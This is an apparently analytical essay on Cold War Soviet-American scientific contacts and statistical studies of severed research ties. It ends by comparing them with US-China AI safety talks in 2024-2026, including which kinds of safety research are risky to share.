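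American scientists had made this argument to Soviet colleagues in the 1960s. Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet fusion research, and another senior Soviet scientist helped persuade their government, and in 1972 the two countries signed the ABM Treaty limiting missile defenses. After Reagan's speech, Soviet scientists wrote an open letter asking whether their American colleagues had changed their minds. Velikhov organized the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat within the Soviet academy to take up the subject.

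Only the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) answered the letter directly, and it had not changed its view. Velikhov invited its leaders to Moscow. FAS had joined a partial boycott over Sakharov, but the pledge it had proposed in 1980 exempted talks on war and peace. Four of its people went in November 1983. Velikhov, who had often visited Princeton's plasma laboratory through the fusion exchange, met them at the airport in a Princeton tie.

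In *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013), von Hippel describes how the Soviet scientists used what they learned. Garwin taught them the weaknesses of the American proposals, such as how easily an enemy could attack a huge laser station in orbit. In 1983 Velikhov led a critical review of Soviet plans for similar lasers. The next year two of his deputies, the space scientist Roald Sagdeev and the military analyst Andrei Kokoshin, wrote a report recommending an "asymmetric response". The Soviet Union would develop countermeasures instead of its own version of SDI, which would cost far more. Velikhov and Sagdeev advised Gorbachev, who told *Time* magazine in 1985 that missile defense was "sheer fantasy".

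It is hard to tell how much of this depended on the Americans. *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) says that Velikhov took part in a Soviet review around 1980 that rejected orbiting interceptors as too costly and too vulnerable. He therefore knew the main objections before Reagan's speech. Garwin could add details about the American designs, and FAS could tell the Soviet scientists that respected Americans still agreed with them. That may have helped them argue with their own weapons designers, some of whom welcomed SDI as a reason for more work.

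Von Hippel writes that most of the missile-defense programs Gorbachev inherited were phased out in the two years after the interview. Westwick (2008) finds in *The strategic offense initiative?* that Soviet preoccupation with SDI lasted longer. In 1987 the Soviet Union tested an X-ray laser and launched an 80-ton test platform for a space laser, but the platform fell into the Pacific. Sagdeev said, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it."

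Westwick also finds that the Soviet scientists did not always calm their leaders' fears. The Sagdeev and Kokoshin report had a chapter on the danger that orbiting weapons could hit targets on the ground, which many Soviet officers already feared. In March 1986 Garwin and two other CISAC physicists told the State Department that such attacks were technically possible but would be much less effective than nuclear weapons. A few weeks later Sagdeev led the Soviet delegation to a three-day meeting with CISAC in Washington, according to a summary by the National Academy of Sciences (1986). But that October Gorbachev raised the same fear with Reagan at the Reykjavik summit. Reagan answered much as the physicists had, and Gorbachev was not reassured.

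For years Moscow refused to agree to deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Washington limited SDI. In April 1985 Jeremy Stone, the head of FAS, told Soviet scientists that they had this backward, because Congress would lose interest in paying for SDI if both sides started disarming. Evangelista (2023) quotes this advice in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* as an example of how scientists tried to influence the other country's politics. Gorbachev separated the two issues almost two years later, in early 1987, after Sakharov and Gorbachev's adviser Aleksandr Yakovlev had both urged him to. That made possible the December 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, but Moscow kept the condition in the talks on long-range missiles until 1989.

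The committee also worked on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the Earth. In December 1983, Velikhov and three colleagues testified about it at a US Senate forum. The Soviet climate modeler Vladimir Alexandrov had used an American Cray supercomputer through climate exchanges. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016) reports that a model that took two days to run in the Soviet Union took about six minutes on the Cray. American intelligence officials worried that other visitors would use such computers to break codes or design weapons, and in 1986 the Reagan administration sought new limits on access. Alexandrov had disappeared in Spain in 1985, and nobody knows what happened to him. Von Hippel thinks the Soviet studies did more to spread concern about nuclear winter than to explain it, partly because Soviet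 computers were limited.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The other well-known case began with a dispute about nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty banned all tests except those underground, which it left out because the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow inside the Soviet Union. In the summer of 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. It wanted to test new warheads and argued that nobody could verify a ban.

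At a conference in Copenhagen that fall, Velikhov told von Hippel that Moscow might let a private foreign group monitor its test site. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had been considering a similar plan. He wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev, but the Soviet foreign ministry rejected his plan. Stone suggested that he try the Soviet academy and invited him to a meeting in Virginia in March 1986, where the Soviet delegation liked the idea.

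Von Hippel flew to Moscow in April with a group of foreign legislators who also wanted to monitor tests. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze served them tea and exchanged pleasantries. When they met Velikhov, he first asked, "Do you have any good ideas?" He and von Hippel agreed to hold a workshop the next month.

Three groups brought proposals to the workshop. The legislators would go ahead only if the United States joined the moratorium, and a seismologist from the US Geological Survey needed US government support, but NRDC could start at once with private money. On 28 May it signed an agreement with the Soviet academy to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. Velikhov urged the Americans to hurry, and by July their seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan with 20 tons of equipment.

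The speed mattered. When Velikhov briefed the Politburo, many members disliked opening Soviet territory without getting anything in return. Gorbachev asked him whether the project should continue. According to Velikhov's account, as reported by von Hippel, he replied that the visiting scientists had already arrived.

The Soviet side did not let the Americans enter the test site itself, according to Amramina and Pilipenko's (2018) Russian history, *The Soviet-American Project on Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests*. The Soviet defense ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons had opposed agreements with the United States on monitoring tests. But the American government was even less welcoming. When Soviet seismologists came in November 1986 to choose places for their stations, the State Department would not let them into Nevada, so they had to choose without seeing the ground.

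### What the seismometers showed

The United States could already detect small explosions from outside the Soviet Union. In 1979 instruments in Norway picked up a half-kiloton chemical explosion at the Kazakhstan site, about 4,000 kilometers away, while an earthquake was shaking the other side of the Pacific. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. The hard part was telling a small nuclear test from an earthquake or a mining blast, especially if someone was trying to hide the test.

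A country might muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In a 1966 American experiment, this weakened the main seismic signal by a factor of about 60, though theorists had predicted 200. It had less effect on higher-frequency vibrations, which stations close to a test site can record well. In 1987 the Soviet side set off 20 tons of chemical explosive (0.02 kilotons) to show how sensitive the new stations were from about 100 kilometers away. The scientists repeated the experiment in Nevada in May 1988, and Velikhov watched the signals arrive there, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success*.

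Amramina and Pilipenko say that the project also helped answer the Reagan administration's accusation that Moscow had repeatedly violated a 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Rock in Kazakhstan and Nevada weakens seismic waves by different amounts, so an analyst who assumed that the two were alike would misjudge the size of Soviet tests. Several American seismologists had already argued that Moscow was keeping to the limit, but Soviet censors cut their articles out of the Western journals in Soviet libraries, along with the articles that accused Moscow of cheating.

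None of this proved a complete ban could be verified. Three stations near a known test site could not monitor the rest of a huge country. *Science* published a more skeptical analysis from the Livermore weapons laboratory, *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*. It concluded that even with a large network inside the Soviet Union, analysts might not identify every underground explosion, and that governments would have to decide how much risk to accept. Livermore designed nuclear weapons and wanted to keep testing, but the point about risk is sound.

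The project's political result was clearer, because Moscow had now let foreign instruments into the country. An aide to Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, later explained that officials had made verification their main public objection to a test ban and that NRDC was trying to undermine that objection. In August 1986 Representative Edward Markey displayed the first recording from Kazakhstan in the House of Representatives, which voted for a one-year halt to all but the smallest tests if Moscow continued its own halt.

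The Senate rejected a similar proposal, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Congress did not force an end to American tests until 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up. Von Hippel reasonably sees the seismometers as one step toward that decision, but the end of the Cold War probably mattered more because it made new warheads seem unnecessary.

### Who was still talking in 1983

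Relations between the Soviet Union and the West were at their worst in the fall of 1983. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September. In November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that ended with a simulated nuclear strike, and some Soviet officials feared it was cover for a real strike. Several channels of communication were open that year, not all of them run by scientists.

| Channel | What happened in 1983 | Where it came from |
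|---|---|---|
| CISAC and its Soviet counterpart | Talks continued, including those on antisatellite weapons | An earlier private arms-control group |
| FAS and Velikhov's committee | Letters after March, visit to Moscow in November | Arms-control lobbying in the 1960s |
| Atomic energy agreement | Renewed in the summer | One of the eleven agreements |
| Transportation agreement | Renewal talks ended after the airliner was shot down | One of the eleven agreements |
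| Missile negotiations in Geneva | Soviet side walked out in late November | Diplomats |
| Embassies and the hot line | Open | Diplomats |

Sagdeev recalled in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that Velikhov was a "very important alternative channel" when the governments were having no serious discussions about nuclear weapons. His description of the governments is too strong for most of 1983, when diplomats were still meeting in Geneva. It better fits the period after the Soviet walkout, since the governments did not resume nuclear negotiations until March 1985. The FAS visitors happened to be in Moscow the week the Soviet negotiators left Geneva.

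No one has shown that scientists helped end either crisis. The FAS group arrived after Able Archer was over. In Project Save the World's *When Soviet and American Scientists Worked Together* (2021), von Hippel credits the peaceful outcome to NATO, which did not escalate when Soviet forces reacted. He does not claim that any scientist passed on a warning or reassurance. The scientists' talks were better suited to slower work, such as explaining why a weapon would fail or how to check compliance with a treaty.

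### Did these contacts grow out of the exchanges?

Most arms-control contacts between Soviet and American scientists began outside the exchanges that were cut back in 1980, and the cutback did not affect them. In 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting at the Pugwash conferences to discuss nuclear weapons. A smaller Soviet-American study group grew out of Pugwash, led on the American side by Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist. Richard Garwin told Peace Magazine that the National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) was the group's direct successor, and that the academy took over after the previous sponsor could no longer support it. Frank von Hippel recalls that Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists made five trips to Moscow before 1970 to press for limits on missile defenses.

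Pugwash continued through the 1980s, and at its workshops Western Europeans argued that both alliances should get rid of tanks and other weapons suited to attack. Kokoshin took up the idea in Moscow, and in October 1987 three of the Europeans and von Hippel wrote to Gorbachev about it. A year later Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. Von Hippel and a group of Americans had just suggested that he start with 1,000, so their advice cannot explain the size of the cut.

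Some of the people in these contacts came from the scientific exchanges. Velikhov got to know Princeton through fusion research, and Artsimovich had run the Soviet fusion program before him. The Geological Survey seismologist whose station design NRDC used was trying to expand an existing agreement with the Soviet academy. If the two countries had never cooperated in fusion or seismology, their scientists would have had fewer acquaintances to call on in 1983. But they had made many of these acquaintances before the cuts, and fusion visits had stopped completely for only two years.

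The talks on reactor safety are a better example of a crisis contact that the cuts broke. The two sides lost several years in which they might have compared safety methods. But according to the NRC, American safety experts had productive meetings with the Soviet side soon after the Chernobyl accident.

### Why Gorbachev listened

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, makes the most detailed case for the scientists' influence. In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), he concludes that foreign and Soviet supporters of disarmament had "considerable success" in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defense. He attributes this partly to the way the Soviet state worked. Outsiders had very few ways to reach its leaders, but a leader who accepted an idea could order the rest of the government to carry it out. As the system opened up after 1989, activists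 could campaign more freely but had less success getting their ideas put into practice.

The seismometer project fits this explanation well. Velikhov needed Gorbachev's support and got American instruments into Kazakhstan within two months. In Washington, Cochran and von Hippel could talk to anyone in Congress, but the administration resisted them for years.

The explanation also depends heavily on Gorbachev, whom Velikhov had known since they were students and accompanied to London in 1984. Another leader might have ignored the same advice. Besides the scientists' influence, Evangelista lists the cost of the arms race, Soviet memories of the Second World War and rough equality between the two nuclear arsenals among the conditions that favored restraint. Abrams (2001), reviewing Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, likewise writes that Gorbachev's positions were "at least in part" a product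 of these contacts.

Evangelista used party archives, but he also relied on interviews with Velikhov, Sagdeev, Stone and Doty, all of whom had reason to think their efforts mattered. Participants can also give one another too much credit. In their 2025 tribute, von Hippel and colleagues write that Velikhov's plans for an international forum in Moscow in February 1987 put "overwhelming pressure" on the Politburo to let Sakharov come home. The forum may have affected the timing of his release, since holding it while he was in exile would have been embarrassing. But they cite no Soviet document to support their claim, and Gorbachev had broader reasons to release him.

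### Party control and Soviet campaigns

Skeptics could point out that the Soviet delegates to CISAC were not acting freely. The party approved them and their instructions, as it had approved delegations to Pugwash since the 1950s. Garwin remembers all the Soviet members leaving the room during meetings of the older study group in Moscow. Velikhov assured the Americans that no word would be missed, which they took to mean that someone was recording them.

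Velikhov's committee also had a political purpose. Von Hippel recalled its first meeting, in May 1983, as "a big set piece" with speeches. Velikhov told him that he wanted Soviet scientists to persuade the American government, through American scientists, to give up missile defense. Moscow wanted the same thing. Defenders of SDI had reason to distrust the American scientists too. *The scientists' opposition to SDI* examines how American opponents' belief in arms control affected their technical judgments. The Soviet committee met supporters of SDI, including the physicist Edward Teller, but its closest partner was an organization that already agreed with it.

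The committee failed to change American opinion, and von Hippel himself calls its direct effect on the American debate "negligible". He knew that Soviet reformers were using him to show their colleagues that foreigners supported their ideas, and he suspected that they liked his organization's name because it made the group sound as if it represented all American scientists.

Party control had an advantage for the Americans. A Soviet delegate with no official standing could have spoken more freely, but nobody in the Kremlin would have had to listen to his report. The Secretariat sent its 1980 decision on the talks to the foreign and defense ministers. Delegates whom the party trusted were probably CISAC's best chance of reaching the people who controlled Soviet weapons.

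The contacts also produced results that embarrassed the Soviet government. In 1987 Velikhov let Cochran bring American congressmen and journalists to a radar station in Siberia that violated the ABM Treaty, and the government later offered to dismantle it. Around the same time Velikhov told Gorbachev, before checking the physics, that Soviet scientists could detect nuclear weapons on ships from miles away, and Gorbachev announced this as a Soviet breakthrough. Two months later, at a workshop in Florida, Velikhov's committee gave the Americans a paper in which it found no technical basis for the claim.

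## Statistical studies of severed scientific contact

Most of the evidence on what the exchanges achieved comes from people who ran them or took part in them. Economists can avoid relying on these accounts by counting papers and citations before and after a political break, and comparing the scientists who had most at stake with those who had least. No such study is known for the American cuts of 1980 to 1982. The closest studies deal with two much bigger events, the breakdown of scientific relations in the First World War and the opening of Soviet science around 1990.

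### The boycott of German science

When war broke out in 1914, British and French scientists lost touch with their colleagues in Germany and its allies. That October, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, publicly defended their army's conduct in Belgium. Allied scientists answered with a boycott that they did not formally end until June 1926. They founded an International Research Council, which kept scientists from the defeated countries out of most international meetings.

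Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals to measure how far scientific contact broke down during and after the First World War. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. It took about 500 days in 1917, and still took about 100 in the early 1920s. Germany sent 70 delegates to the main mathematics congress in 1912, none in 1920 or 1924, and 106 in 1928.

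The economists then collected papers from 160 leading journals up to 1930 and recorded which recent research each paper cited. Citations to work from the enemy camp fell by 85 percent relative to citations to work from home. This figure measures the gap between two shares, which widens when enemy citations fall or domestic ones rise. The yearly estimates imply that the enemy share itself still fell sharply, from about a quarter of recent citations before the war to about 7 percent at the lowest point.

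Citations of enemy work apparently fell because scientists did not know about the newer papers. Spiteful refusal to credit work they knew about explains little of the fall, because they went on citing pre-1914 enemy papers much as they had before.

Iaria and colleagues tested whether this ignorance hurt research by comparing fields that had depended on the enemy's best work with fields that had not. Among American biochemists' citations to leading research, for example, 32 percent had gone to work from the enemy camp, mostly from Germany, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. After 1914 the output of a field like biochemistry fell by about a third relative to a field like biology. The estimated loss was 55 percent for Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent on enemy research. In fields like biochemistry, the already tiny chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel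 nomination almost disappeared.

After the Allies imposed the boycott, citations fell somewhat more among Allied scientists than among the scientists they boycotted. Output in the dependent fields had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

The war itself could have caused much of this. The economists therefore compared fields within the same camp and year, allowed for combat and deaths in each country, and left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. They also checked the scientists against more than 6,500 obituaries and did not find unusually many deaths among those who had relied on foreign research. Lost knowledge is a good explanation because the main result survived these checks and a similar decline appeared within the United States, where there was no fighting.

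The boycott's effects are much harder to separate from those of the war before it. Enemy citations were at least as depressed in the boycott years as during the fighting, but an author writing in 1919 was drawing on research from 1915 to 1919, much of which had arrived very late. Scientists who had depended on friendly foreign countries also seem to have lost output, about half as much in the main comparison, though the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the damage may have come from a general breakdown in mail and travel, which a peacetime boycott would not cause.

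The study does not test whether the boycott changed German conduct, but it records that the German academies declined when the council finally invited Germany to join in 1926.

### Soviet mathematics comes into view

The collapse of the Soviet Union was close to the reverse experiment. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely on their own since the 1930s. In 1936 the newspaper *Pravda* attacked the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin, partly for saving his main results for foreign journals. From then on his colleagues published almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian. The restrictions ended around 1990, and more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians eventually emigrated.

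Borjas and Doran (2012) found in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that the long separation had left the two countries strong in different areas of mathematics. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Soviet and American mathematicians had written almost no papers together before 1990, although the interacademy program had been running for thirty years.

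After 1990, the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled. Some of those citations were to new papers, but the share going to Soviet papers from before 1990 also rose, to about 40 percent above its earlier trend. Many of these older papers had been available in English for years, because American organizations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949. The most likely explanation is that few Americans had been reading them.

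The same thing had happened in space science. In January 1962 NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the belt in 1959, and two translated journals had already reported it in English. Other Soviet work never reached English readers, because Soviet scientists often put their best results in books, and Western publishers translated very few of them. Telephoning a colleague was hardly practical either, because Moscow's international exchange had 16 circuits to the United States.

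In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had already studied problems of that kind extensively, a discovery he called "a whole new world".

The citation figures may exaggerate the change, because a mathematician who moved from Moscow to an American university and kept citing his own old papers could raise the American total even if no American had learned from them. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, avoided this problem by leaving out papers with Soviet authors. They checked the references in 1,012 papers from leading journals around 1990. Citations to Soviet work still rose more in the subfields where Soviet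 mathematicians had been strongest, although one of their four measures was not statistically significant.

Personal contact seems to have helped people notice old papers. Ganguli matched papers that Russian scientists had published in Soviet times, before moving to the United States, with similar papers by scientists who did not move. After the move, the migrants' old papers gained citations relative to the matched papers. Matching cannot rule out that American universities hired people whose work was already becoming fashionable. The migrants also spread ideas more in chemistry and the life sciences than in physics and mathematics, so contact may not have mattered most in mathematics.

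These results weaken the argument that journals could replace visits. They fit the experience of the American fusion researchers, who often learned during a visit which Russian papers were worth translating.

### How the influx hurt some Americans

Borjas and Doran's main finding is less encouraging for supporters of contact. They measured how closely the earlier work of 29,392 American mathematicians matched the fields in which Soviet mathematicians published, then compared each person's output before and after 1992. A mathematician whose fields matched the Soviet ones perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one with no match. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the 6.8 that the average American mathematician published in that time.

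Hardly anyone was at either extreme, so the typical loss was smaller. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the ten most prolific Americans scored from about zero to 0.63.

An influx of knowledge can hurt people who are already in a field because jobs, journal pages and readers' attention are limited. The 336 Soviet mathematicians who settled in the United States averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, four times the American average. In the 1991–92 hiring season, citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13 percent of new faculty jobs in mathematics, and unemployment among new American PhDs reached a record 12 percent. Americans in Soviet-style fields became less likely to write a highly cited paper, and the weaker ones more often moved to lesser institutions or stopped publishing.

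The newcomers' papers roughly made up for those the Americans no longer wrote. The total output of American mathematics therefore did not shrink, but the study found no evidence that it grew much either.

This does not show that Soviet ideas were bad for American research, because the estimate combines the effect of the ideas with that of the people who brought them. Counting papers also makes some useful changes look like losses. An American who dropped a problem because someone in Leningrad had already solved it would publish less, but he would avoid wasting more time on it.

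Agrawal and colleagues tried to separate the effect of Soviet ideas from the effect of competition for jobs. They looked at the size of research teams in theoretical mathematics from 1970 to 2010, on the theory that when there is more to know, people specialize and need more coauthors. In the three subfields where Soviet work had been most prominent, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 before 1990 to 1.78 afterward, compared with a rise from 1.26 to 1.55 in the three where it had been least prominent. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that teams in the first group had grown by an extra 8 percent.

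The same pattern appeared in Japanese journals, although Japan had no documented influx of Soviet mathematicians. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), also reports the effect outside the United States, so competition for jobs is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, larger teams do not necessarily do better mathematics, and the difference took about eight years to become statistically clear and then kept growing, which is slower than expected if a sudden release of knowledge caused it.

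Restored contact helped scientists who stayed in the East less than many people had hoped. *How have the Eastern European countries of the former Warsaw Pact developed since 1990?* (2013) compared publications from ten countries, including Russia, Ukraine and Poland, in 1990, 2000 and 2011. On average, the countries' output did not improve greatly, and joint papers with foreign scientists increased less than expected. Russian science lost much of its funding and many of its people in the 1990s, and these losses may have offset any benefit from contact. The study can't test this because it has no comparison group of similar countries that stayed closed.

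### Russia since 2022 and China since 2018

American and Russian scientists worked together through the 1990s and 2000s. Relations worsened when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and cooperation quickly collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Doel wrote in October 2025 that international forums had excluded Russian scientists and that joint papers had appeared without their Russian authors' names. American scientists willing to start or continue a project with Russians had become hard to find.

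The debate has closely resembled the one in 1980. Some Americans want to isolate Russian scientists as part of a wider effort to get Russian citizens to demand reform, and want the money spent on Ukraine instead. Others say that science is international and that scientists should not be punished for what their government does. Defenders of contact preserved most of the framework in the 1980s, but Doel finds that the advocates of isolation have won the argument this time.

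She suggests that Americans now have less to lose. During the Cold War they often needed a Soviet partner to get data about Soviet territory, but today they can get much of it through global networks. That is plausible for climate or earthquake research, though less so for Arctic fieldwork on Russian soil. Her essay is a historian's comparison without counts of papers or citations, so it does not show how much either side has lost. The war was in its fourth year when she wrote, and the isolation had not produced the reform its advocates wanted. Russia was also under heavy economic sanctions, so even a change of policy would have been hard to credit to scientists.

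A study of Russian losses would have the same problem as the study of the First World War. Scientists have left the country, and the war and the economic sanctions affect those who stayed. A fall in Russian publications could come from any of these.

The cooling of scientific relations between the United States and China since 2018 resembles the early 1980s in that the two countries are not at war and can read each other's journals. But American and Chinese scientists were writing many papers together when it began, which Americans and Soviets had hardly ever done. A fall in joint papers would show how much cooperation had shrunk but not what either country had lost, because scientists can find new partners or publish alone. China also closed its borders during the pandemic, so a decline after 2020 has at least two possible causes. A better test would follow scientists who had relied heavily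 on the other country's research and compare them with others at home who had not, as Iaria and colleagues did for 1914.

### What carries over to the 1980s

The conditions in 1980 were much milder than in either of the well-studied cases.

| Episode | Access to the other side's papers | Movement of scientists | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| War and boycott, 1914–26 | Delays of months, and over a year at worst | Very little, recovering in the 1920s | World war and its aftermath |
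| Soviet collapse, from about 1990 | Much easier | More than 1,000 mathematicians emigrated | Soviet science lost its funding |
| American cuts, 1980–82 | Journals still circulated | Fewer meetings, but many individual visits continued | Worsening relations and tight exchange budgets |

The estimates from the First World War are far too large to apply to the 1980s. In 1982 an American physicist could still read Soviet journals in translation and, in some fields, invite a Soviet colleague. Few scientists had traveled between the two countries even before the cuts. The fusion program, for example, lost perhaps 130 man-weeks of visits each way over two years. A loss of that size could matter a good deal to a few laboratories without changing the output of American physics.

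The losses in the 1980s were probably uneven, as they were after 1914, when the scientists who suffered most were those who had relied on the other side's very best work. In the 1980s, those would have been scientists in fields such as laser physics and turbulence. *The geopolitics of knowledge* (2026), which groups countries by what their scientists study, supports this. From 1983 to the mid-1990s, the group around the United States specialized in medicine, the life sciences and the social sciences, and the group around the Soviet Union in physics, mathematics and engineering. Most American biologists would hardly have noticed a cut. The data begin after the cuts, so they cannot show whether the cuts pushed the two groups further apart. But the groups outlasted the Soviet Union by several years, which suggests that a few canceled meetings would not have changed them much.

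The finding that Americans had overlooked Soviet mathematics is harder to apply. It suggests that Americans learned things from visits that they would not have picked up from journals, and so lost something when visits were cut. But they had overlooked this work even at the height of the exchanges in the 1970s. In mathematics, at least, the official visits had been too few to make Soviet research widely known. Cutting them would have had little effect on the average mathematician, but could have hurt someone like Diaconis, who needed one particular conversation.

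The harm to American careers after 1992 had almost no counterpart in the 1980s, because exchange visitors went home when their visits ended and did not apply for American jobs. That harm is therefore not evidence that cutting exchanges protected American scientists.

The statistical studies measure citations, papers and team sizes. None of them tests whether a government changed its conduct because its scientists had lost contact with foreigners.

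A researcher could still test the effect of the 1980 to 1982 cuts directly. Participation in the energy agreement fell to zero, while work under the atomic energy agreement mostly continued. If the cuts hid Soviet research from Americans, American citations to recent Soviet papers should have fallen more in the fields covered by the energy agreement than in those covered by the atomic energy agreement. The main obstacle is the short record before the cuts. According to Borjas and Doran, the citation database they used systematically records authors' locations only from about 1978, which leaves two years of normal contact for comparison.

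## Whether the comparison holds for AI safety dialogue

American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss the dangers of AI while their countries compete to build the most capable systems. Either government could break off the talks to punish the other, as Washington did when it cut scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union in 1980. The Soviet case is a useful guide to the result only to the extent that the AI talks resemble those exchanges.

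### The talks so far

The US and Chinese governments have rarely met about AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that officials held a first dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and planned more. The next one came more than two years later. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes it as the first under the Trump administration.

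| Date | Who met | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials, in Geneva | Plans for further talks |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Agreement that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Beijing | Discussion of an official AI dialogue, with no formal arrangement |
| 20 September 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, in New York | Promise of further talks, and an American proposal for an alert system |
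| Late September 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Washington | Agreement on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen | Agreement, according to Bessent, that humans will take part in military decisions that use AI |

The two governments described the September agreement slightly differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese government called it an AI dialogue and said the next exchange would be "in November".

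It is unclear whether that round took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but afterward he announced the understanding on military AI, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how that understanding will work. When the Chinese magazine Caixin published an article by Gilad Abiri (2026) on 24 November about what the dialogue should cover next, it still described the next round as due that month.

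Unofficial contact has been steadier. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Western and Chinese scientists also meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although Americans write most of their AI safety papers without foreign coauthors. The United States and China both contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety.

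Washington works more closely with its allies. The American and British AI safety institutes, which are government testing bodies, have tested models together. In November 2026 the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. China News Service (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked about the agreement, criticized closed "small circles" but said Beijing and Washington were still in touch about the Shenzhen summit.

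### When Beijing broke off talks

China has also suspended talks as a sanction. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House, arrived in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. Three days later, the Chinese foreign ministry suspended climate talks with the United States and canceled several military meetings. The US government approved a $1.1 billion arms sale to Taiwan less than a month after that. Biden and Xi agreed in November to resume the climate talks, though American policy on Taiwan had not visibly changed.

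Beijing may have gained something indirectly, since the next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of going to Taipei. But China had also fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan the day after Pelosi left, which was a much stronger reason for caution than a pause in climate talks.

In July 2024 China's foreign ministry put off a second round of nuclear arms-control talks, this time over American arms sales to Taiwan. The sales continued, with a package worth about $2 billion that October. China did not lose much either, because the two sides had held only one round and it had long been reluctant to discuss its much smaller arsenal. Suspending the talks evidently did not stop Xi from joining Biden four months later in a narrow promise to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms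 Control in China* (2026) reports Trump's claim that arms control came up again at the Beijing summit of May 2026.

These suspensions worked no better as leverage than the American cuts of the 1980s. Both governments cared far more about Taiwan than about the talks, just as Moscow had cared more about Afghanistan than about scientific meetings.

### What AI safety talks could leak

Bucknall and colleagues sort safety research by how dangerous it would be to share with a rival. They consider four risks. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They conclude that rivals can more easily cooperate on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure or evaluations (tests of what a model can do).

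One of the safer options is for governments to agree on what counts as an "AI incident" and what to report about one, which would mostly mean writing down what both sides already know. Sharing methods for checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model is also unlikely to improve anyone's models. But an inspector in a data center might learn about its chips or security, and a rival that helped design the checking system could build in a way to cheat. The proposed remedy is to develop the system in public and pay people to find its flaws.

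Tests for dangerous abilities are a riskier subject for exchange. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers may have to reveal what they know about attacks or about their own networks. They also need ways to get the model's best performance, which can help developers improve their systems. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" once improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some systems. Joint tests may also give visitors privileged access to the models. Other kinds of testing are fairly safe to discuss, such as checking whether a model produces biased or false statements.

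That example shows a weakness in the comparison with the 1980s. The know-how that worried the Corson panel took months of laboratory work to pass on, so short meetings carried little risk. In AI, a valuable technique may fit into one sentence. American officials could limit the fusion exchange to theory and experiment, but AI has no equally clear line between a safe idea and a useful engineering trick.

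The official agenda includes topics from both ends of the scale. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Discussing protocols, such as which tests a developer should run and who should see the results, is much less risky than comparing ways to get a model to reveal its most dangerous abilities. The incident channel belongs near the safer end.

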